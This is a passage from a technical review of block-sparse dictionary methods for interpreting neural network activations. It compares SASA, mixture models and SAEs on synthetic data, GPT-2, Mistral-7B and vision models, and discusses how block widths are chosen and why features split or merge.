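| True subspaces and supports given | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| SMixAE, as published / repaired | 0.71 / 0.85 |
| MFA, as published / repaired | 0.38 / 0.88 |

This version of the SAE allowed negative coefficients, so a non-negativity constraint does not explain why it did worse. It could also use as many atoms per feature as the feature has dimensions. Its low score means that no set of atoms that small captured the whole feature, although other atoms may have captured the rest.

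The data suit block dictionaries unusually well. Fel and colleagues added no noise, chose the active features uniformly at random, and reported each method's best settings from a sweep. The best settings for the vanilla version included four active blocks, which is the true number of active features. On real activations, we cannot choose settings by comparing the results with the true subspaces. The test is also easier because the active features span only about seven of the 128 dimensions on average, whereas SASA's active blocks on GPT-2 have a total of 120 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space. The block dictionary that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on similar data scored only 0.77, so the result may depend on tuning.

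Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test covers larger features and adds a little noise. With 64 active coordinates, SASA captured almost every 16-dimensional subspace in one block of width 16 and explained 96% of the variance, close to the TopK SAE's 93%. With 32 active coordinates and blocks of width 8, SASA used about two blocks per subspace and explained 83%, compared with 47% for the SAE. SASA achieved these results without the nuclear-norm penalty that the theorem relies on. It did worse than the SAE on one-dimensional features, where it explained 92% of the variance with 32 active coordinates and the SAE explained nearly 100%.

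### Why a mixture is not a sum

MFA, a mixture of factor analysers, also uses low-dimensional subspaces but combines them differently. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply it to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre $\mu_c$ and a few directions of variation $W_c$, and generates an activation by choosing one region:

$$x=\mu_c+W_cz+\varepsilon .$$

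MFA is a block model with exactly one active block. If an activation could have come from several regions, MFA averages their reconstructions with weights that add up to 1. The weights express uncertainty about which region the activation came from, so they cannot represent several features that are present together.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits the reconstruction. Suppose four orthogonal features of equal length are active. The best choice of weights gives each feature ¼, so the reconstruction has a quarter of the right length and explains $1-(\tfrac34)^2$, or 44%, of the activation's squared length. In Fel and colleagues' test, MFA's overall reconstruction levelled off at about 47% of the variance.

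To repair it, they treated MFA's subspaces as blocks, selected the few that best fit each activation, and solved for all their coordinates together by least squares. The rise from 0.38 to 0.88 suggests that MFA had learned useful subspaces but combined them wrongly. But their procedure also allows some further training as a block dictionary, which could account for part of the gain. They describe the repair as a heuristic because it drops MFA's assumption about how activations arise.

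SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026, is closer to a block dictionary. It passes the activation through many small groups of units, called experts, each with a low-dimensional code. A partly rectifying function distorts negative values before they reach these codes, and SMixAE shares the selection of experts across a batch of inputs. Fel and colleagues removed the rectification and selected experts separately for each input, keeping those with the longest codes. They report only the combined effect, so we do not know which change mattered more.

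### SASA against flat SAEs on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2. They trained each dictionary on 300 million tokens, with 24,576 atoms and a target of 120 active coefficients, but only SASA used normalised inputs and a learning rate that increased gradually at the start of training.

Their main measure is feature absorption, which occurs when the latents that normally represent a feature fail to respond and other latents represent it instead. The standard benchmark uses the first letters of words. A linear classifier finds the direction in activation space for a property such as "starts with L", and a few latents that predict this property well become its main latents. Full absorption means all the main latents are inactive on a word that starts with L, while another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component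 along that direction. Mean absorption also counts cases where the main latents respond too weakly.

| Measure | SASA | Best flat SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full first-letter absorption | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean first-letter absorption | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Full absorption, concept families | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Member prediction, up to 6 atoms | 86.2% | 68.9% |
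| Member prediction, up to 24 atoms | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Preserved model performance | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first-letter result depends on sparsity. With 60 active coefficients, BatchTopK has slightly less full absorption than SASA (14.8% against 16.3%). The benchmark also scores each SASA coordinate separately, so rotating the basis inside a block could change the score without meaningfully changing the dictionary.

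The test on concept families avoids this problem by treating a whole block as one unit. It covers ten families, including weekdays, months, colours and countries. SASA had the lowest mean absorption at all three sparsity levels, which is better evidence that blocks keep related values together.

Member prediction tests whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present. For example, a classifier predicted the weekday from the code of one SASA block or from up to six SAE latents. But a latent qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE has one latent per weekday, each is active on about a seventh of the examples, so none qualifies, even though together they would identify the day perfectly. The result therefore shows that SASA represents the family and its members in one unit, but not that the flat SAEs lack the information.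 The gap between the methods also narrows from 17 to 8 percentage points when each can use up to 24 atoms.

SASA scores lower on two other measures, preserved performance and interpretability. Preserved performance measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and zeros score 0%. SASA loses 1.3% on this scale, three to four times as much as the flat SAEs. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a unit and uses the description to predict where the unit is active. A block that contains several related values may be harder to describe in one phrase, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the block is less coherent.

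### Months and weekdays in Mistral-7B

To test whether the model uses SASA's blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi changed activations at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They chose the eight-dimensional block whose code length best separated month names from other tokens, and chose another for weekdays in the same way. In prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", they removed the part of the first weekday's activation that lay in the block's subspace. They then measured the total probability the model gave to weekday names as the next token.

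Removing the block's component lowered this probability from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, it fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random eight-dimensional subspace had no visible effect, and subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed component changed the probability by at most 0.3 percentage points. The effect was therefore specific to the block, not due to the size of the change. The model still often predicted a month or weekday, so the block does not hold all the information behind these predictions.

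In a second test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added the block's average contribution for months or weekdays. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7% and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. Vectors of the same length from other blocks or in random directions never raised either probability above 12% at normal or double strength.

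These experiments show that the blocks affect whether the model names a month or a weekday. They do not test whether moving within a block changes which month or weekday it names, because the measure adds up all the names. The second test adds one fixed vector, which a flat dictionary could also supply, and Dalili and Mahdavi did not run it with SAE latents. The geometry inside the block is more suggestive, because the average codes for the twelve months form a ring in calendar order. But the months are not confined to one block, since eight blocks met the criteria for responding to month names, and two of them supplied 67% of the total code length.

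### One block for every curve orientation

Experiments with controlled images come closer to a known answer. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves at particular orientations. In 2024, Gorton found SAE latents that respond to many of the orientations between those the neurons cover, but each latent still covers only a narrow range. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with 16-dimensional blocks and found one block that stayed active for curves at every orientation.

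As a curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues divided this loop into Fourier components, which repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three components account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The second has the same value when the curve is rotated by 180°, which explains why some curve neurons respond at two opposite orientations. Each component occupies its own plane, so the feature spans at least six dimensions, although a single angle describes it.

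A Fourier analysis can find some variance at any frequency, so the researchers checked whether the dictionary had created the higher components. They passed an artificial input with only the first component through the same block, and no others appeared. When they added noise with as much energy as the real higher components, the second and third components each had only 0.04% of the variance. In the network's own response, the second and third have 26% and 17%, so the higher components come from the network, although the block reduces their relative size.

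This is strong evidence that one block can hold a feature that is split across several neurons or SAE latents. It does not show that the block's subspace is exactly right, because the experimenters knew each curve's orientation but not which subspace the network uses to represent it. A test on the vision model DINOv3 has the same limit. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving sun and found a block whose code length followed the amount of sunlight on every object. Brightness is also a single number, so the match does not show that the feature needs several dimensions.

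### How far does synthetic success carry over?

Synthetic tests show that training can work when activations are sparse sums of low-dimensional features, but they cannot show that a trained network's activations have this form. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun acknowledge that the structure of real representations is not known in advance and doubt that block sparsity suits every domain. They expect a poor match if the method is applied directly to language or video. SASA's results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B show that blocks can still be useful for language, but blocks can be useful without recovering the underlying subspaces.

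Member prediction illustrates the difference. Suppose feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, so that the data cannot distinguish the true block $V_1$ from a tilted one, $V_1+V_2T$. Because

$$V_1z_1+V_2z_2=(V_1+V_2T)\,z_1+V_2\,(z_2-Tz_1),$$

the tilted dictionary reconstructs every activation equally well and gives the first block exactly the same code $z_1$. A classifier that reads this code would be just as accurate with the wrong subspace as with the right one.

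## What happens when the number and size of the blocks are unknown?

Before training any of these block dictionaries, we have to choose the number of blocks ($G$), the width of each block ($b$), and how many blocks may be active at once ($s$). For real activations, nobody knows the right values.

When each feature is a single direction, guessing the wrong number of features does limited harm. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that a flat dictionary with too few atoms still approximately recovers the most common true directions. The proof assumes that the dictionary is close to optimal and has the right sparsity, and that any two features sometimes occur apart. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, about 70% of the features found by an SAE with 4,096 latents also appeared in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. The proof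 does not cover blocks, where the analyst must also choose a width, and a wrong width can change which features share a block.

### Why reconstruction error cannot set the width

If $G$ and $s$ stay fixed, wider blocks can always fit at least as well, because their extra atoms can go unused. This is consistent with what Fel and colleagues found when they trained 288 dictionaries on activations from the vision model DINOv3, with block widths $b$ from 1 to 32. Reconstruction improved steadily with $b$, and it also improved with larger $G$ or $s$.

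If we instead fix the total number of active coefficients, reconstruction favours the narrowest blocks rather than the widest. A flat dictionary ($b=1$) can then activate any combination of that many atoms, including every combination that a block dictionary allows, so it can fit at least as well as a dictionary with wider blocks. With 120 active coefficients, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the share of GPT-2's performance preserved after reconstruction fell from 99.0% for blocks of width 2 to 98.4% for width 8.

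Interpretability benchmarks also give conflicting results. With 30 active coefficients, reducing the width from 6 to 2 lowered mean absorption from 14.9% to 7.7% on the first-letter test, but raised it from 7.9% to 19.3% on concept families such as weekdays and colours.

### Choosing the width by description length

Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. To choose that accuracy, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured performance on three tasks. Performance on classification and segmentation hardly dropped until the explained variance fell below about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%.

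The description length has four terms:

$$L=\log_2\binom Gs+\sum_g p_g\sum_{j=1}^{b}\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)+\sum_a\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\rho_a}{\delta}\Big)+\frac{G\,b(d-b)}{2N}\log_2N .$$

From left to right, the terms are the description lengths of the active blocks' identities, their coordinates, the residual left after reconstruction, and the dictionary, with the last shared over $N$ activations. Here $p_g$ is how often block $g$ is active, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its code along its principal axes, $\rho_a$ are the variances of the residual, and $\delta$ is the allowed error. Wider blocks leave a smaller residual but have more coordinates to describe, so the total can be smallest at a moderate width.

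At the 80% level, the minimum for the Grassmannian version was at a block width of two to four dimensions, and this width decreased as $G$ grew. For the vanilla version, the minimum was at one to three dimensions. The group lasso version tolerated the widest blocks. The minima are shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the general preference for moderate widths more than any exact value.

The comparison with flat dictionaries is less conclusive than it looks because the dictionaries differ in size. Fel and colleagues plot each curve against the block width $b$, with the number of blocks $G$ and the number of active blocks $s$ fixed. The flat dictionary at $b=1$ therefore has only a third as many atoms and active coefficients as the dictionary at $b=3$, and its longer description may partly reflect its smaller size. Naming the active units also takes the same number of bits at every width,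 so the curves don't show the bits saved by naming 16 of 8,192 three-dimensional blocks (164 bits) instead of 48 of 24,576 single atoms (497 bits).

### How many dimensions does a block use?

Individual features may differ in dimension even if one block width works best overall, so Fel and colleagues also measured how much of its width each block uses. Their main measure is the stable rank, which is the total variance of a block's code divided by the variance along its strongest axis. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even for blocks of width 16, and they conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional.

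Another of their measures, the effective rank, is computed from the entropy of the variances and gave a different result. It kept growing in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, reaching about ten for blocks of width 16, and stayed near three only in the group lasso version. The effective rank gives weak axes more weight than the stable rank does. For example, a block with variance 1 along one axis and 0.15 along each of fifteen others has a stable rank of 3.3 but an effective rank of 12. Neither measure can show whether the weak axes belong to the feature or come from interference.

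SASA's nuclear-norm penalty is meant to remove such axes during training. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on synthetic sums of eight features, drawn from 128 features with one to eight dimensions, using 128 blocks of width 10. They measured how many dimensions a block used by counting the singular values needed to make up 90% of its reconstruction map's squared size. Without the penalty, blocks for one-dimensional features used 7.1 dimensions on average and blocks for eight-dimensional features used 8.1. With it, the averages were 4.2 and 7.9, which separates narrow features from wide ones but still overstates the dimension of the narrowest. The penalty also lowered the explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

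A calculation for one block suggests why a stronger penalty might not help. If the inputs assigned to the block have average squared variation $m$ along some axis, the penalty $\lambda$ scales the reconstruction along that axis by $1-\lambda/(2m)$, and removes the axis if $\lambda\ge2m$. When two features are equally long and equally frequent, each axis of an eight-dimensional feature has an eighth of the variation of a one-dimensional feature. Spare axes pick up variation from other active features, so a penalty large enough to remove all of them could also remove real axes of high-dimensional features.

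### One feature in two blocks

Even when the blocks are more than wide enough and the number of active features is known, a feature may end up in more than one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram studied this on the same 128 synthetic features they used to test regrouping. Their Grassmannian block dictionaries had 256 blocks of width 3, and four blocks could be active, matching the true number of active features. On average, the best-matching block explained 77% of a feature's variance.

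Across ten random seeds, lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always ended up in one block. The other shapes were each captured in a single block in some runs but not in others. Either one or two blocks were enough to explain 80% of a feature's variance, or even eight were not. Every feature ended up in a single block in at least one run, so none was impossible to capture. Results were similar with and without correlations between features, so correlations did not cause the failures either.

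Features split when there were twice as many blocks as features, and they still split with 128 blocks, exactly one per feature. Allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse, and with eight active blocks every feature split.

When a feature split in two, the blocks usually covered nearly orthogonal parts of it, whereas the tiles of a flat SAE cover different regions. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training. The two blocks in a pair began responding to the feature at around the third epoch, and their subspaces grew more similar until they overlapped about twice as much as random pairs. Then they moved apart until almost orthogonal.

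Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axes. Each block then receives gradients only from the samples on which it is active, which reinforces the differences between them. Suppose, for example, that the feature is a circle, one block covers the horizontal axis, another covers the vertical axis, and only the block with the longer code stays active. The horizontal block is then active on points near its own axis, where the vertical coordinate accounts for just 18% of the variance, so training only weakly pushes the block to learn that coordinate.

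Even a weak incentive should have some effect, however, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the split persists. Two complementary blocks reconstruct a sample best when both are active, but that uses two of the four places. The pairs were active together only somewhat more often than chance. Removing the auxiliary loss for unused blocks made little difference, as did changing whether the number of active blocks decreased gradually during training.

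### Tournament Top-K

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects blocks. For each sample, it works as follows:

1. Go through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest.
2. Skip a block if its overlap with an already accepted block exceeds 0.1, and credit the accepted block with a win. Otherwise accept it.
3. If the overlap between two blocks ever exceeds 0.5, let the one with more wins exclude the other in all later contests.
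4. Stop when $s$ blocks are accepted.

The overlap counts only directions that the blocks use. The contests start after about 16 epochs because many blocks overlap early in training before settling on different features. Jerpelea and Ananthram estimate that the lower threshold identifies a real split only about a third of the time, so decisions based on it are reversible.

If two blocks do share a feature, the rule stops them from dividing the work on any one sample. Each must reconstruct the whole feature on the samples where it is accepted, so both move towards the same subspace. Their overlap then passes 0.5, which ordinary training never reaches, and one of them loses the feature for good. On the data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered curved shapes rose from 0.77 to 0.90. (This 0.77 is a share of shapes, not the average explained variance above.)

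The rule assumes that blocks for different features barely overlap. This was true of the random subspaces in this test but may not be true in a trained network. Related features that lie close together, like the words in the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, could exclude each other even when both are present.

### Merged features and blocks of mixed size

Blocks of equal width also cause the opposite problem of merging unrelated features. Half of the features were lines but every block had three dimensions, so a single block sometimes held up to three unrelated lines. The training loss doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't penalize width and a merged block fits at least as well. When features are independent, any given pair occurs together in only about one sample in 1,355, so the loss is nearly the same for the merged and correct arrangements.

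Merging was more systematic in block crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of two models from one shared code. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a single block often held a feature specific to one model and a feature specific to the other. The two decoders can use different coordinates of the block, so the features need not interfere. Reserving some blocks for each model in advance made this merging much rarer.

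A natural fix for merged lines is to supply blocks of several widths and let training match features to them. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. All four selection rules failed:

- **Longest code.** Three-dimensional blocks have longer codes on average, so they were selected too often. Most lines ended up in them, and the recovery of curved features collapsed.
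- **Length divided by $\sqrt b$.** This favoured one-dimensional blocks too strongly.
- **Length minus a cost proportional to $b$.** This failed in a similar way, although the cost was adjustable.
- **A threshold for each block, with a penalty on the number of active blocks.** This replaced the fixed number of active blocks but did not help.

Geometry explains the second result. Suppose a three-dimensional feature has length 1. Its own block gets a score of $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.58. The squares of the feature's three coordinates add up to 1, so at least one coordinate is $1/\sqrt3$ or larger in absolute value. If one-dimensional blocks lie along the three axes, one of them always scores at least as high as the feature's own block.

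Jerpelea and Ananthram confirmed by measurement that the mixed dictionary would have had a lower loss than the ordinary one if training had assigned features to blocks optimally. But features settle in a block during the first epochs, and gradient descent does not move them to better blocks because doing so raises the loss for a long time before lowering it.

### Can labels organise the blocks?

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled images to decide what some blocks should represent. It keeps the vanilla architecture and initializes one block for each of 75 object categories with the strongest directions in the image patches that show that object. After some ordinary training, it adds two losses. One trains a chosen block to reconstruct the difference between the object's patches and the background, and the other trains the length of a block's code to indicate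 where the object is.

With guidance and 4,096 blocks of width 12, the best block for a category captured 42.8% of the object's contrast with the background, compared with 21.4% without guidance. Guidance also lowered the explained variance of the activations from 80.4% to 76.9%. Most of the gain in contrast came from the added losses, while the starting directions mainly helped to locate objects.

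One guided block captured 42.5% of the contrast, and four captured 52.1%. In the unguided dictionary, one block captured only 23.3%, but four together captured 44.9%, so much of the information was present but spread over several blocks.

Some of the benefit extended to categories that Chang and Krutsylo left out of the guidance. In dictionaries with 75 blocks, a single block detected 66.1% of the images containing an object from one of these categories, compared with 57.2% without guidance, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. However, labels do not determine the right block width, because these scores also improve with wider blocks. Increasing the width from 8 to 12 improved both the captured contrast and the reconstruction.

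Their synthetic test is more directly relevant to why features split. They rebuilt the data with 128 known features and trained dictionaries with 256 blocks of width 4.

| Dictionary | Feature variance in its matched block | Variance explained overall |
|---|---|---|
| Grassmannian | 86.8% | 92.0% |
| Group lasso | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Vanilla | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Vanilla with guidance | 98.2% | 98.0% |

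The Grassmannian version, the only one that Jerpelea and Ananthram examined, did worst, so their results may overstate how much other block dictionaries split features. The guided run had access to the true contribution of every feature, which isn't available in real networks, so its recovery score is unsurprising. Its better reconstruction is more informative because it used the same encoder, decoder and number of updates as the vanilla version. Ordinary training therefore failed to find a solution that was better even by its own criterion.

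### Ambiguity or failed training?

A failure is an ambiguity if the correct arrangement fits the data no better than the learned one. More training cannot fix it, so the analyst has to add an assumption. If the correct arrangement has a lower loss, the failure comes from the optimisation. Both kinds of failure occur in the synthetic results.

| Failure | Does the correct arrangement have a lower loss? | Cause |
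|---|---|---|
| Wide blocks contain spare axes | No, unless width has a cost | Ambiguity |
| One block holds several lines | No, the merged block fits at least as well | Ambiguity |
| Features split when eight blocks may be active for four features | Not necessarily, since each feature can use two blocks | Ambiguity |
| Features split when only four blocks may be active | Probably, since a split feature takes a place from another | Mostly optimisation |
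| Features settle in blocks of the wrong width | Yes, by direct measurement | Optimisation |

The theory of block uniqueness predicts the ambiguities because it requires the right block width and a limit on active blocks that matches the data. The evidence on splits with four active blocks is less direct than the evidence on mixed widths. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not report a comparison between the loss of a split dictionary and that of a correct one. Also, the guided run improved on the vanilla version, not on the Grassmannian version they used.

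In trained networks, the two causes are hard to separate. When Jerpelea and Ananthram applied block dictionaries to DINOv3 and to the image model CLIP, with 64 active blocks, most features were spread over several blocks. Poor optimisation could explain this, but 64 may also be more blocks than many image patches need, in which case splitting a feature carries no penalty. One could check this by replacing two blocks suspected of being halves of one feature with a single block that spans both, reducing its width to the original $b$, and continuing training with the same $s$. A lower final loss than the split dictionary reaches with equal extra training would suggest poor optimisation, while an equal loss would leave the grouping undecided.
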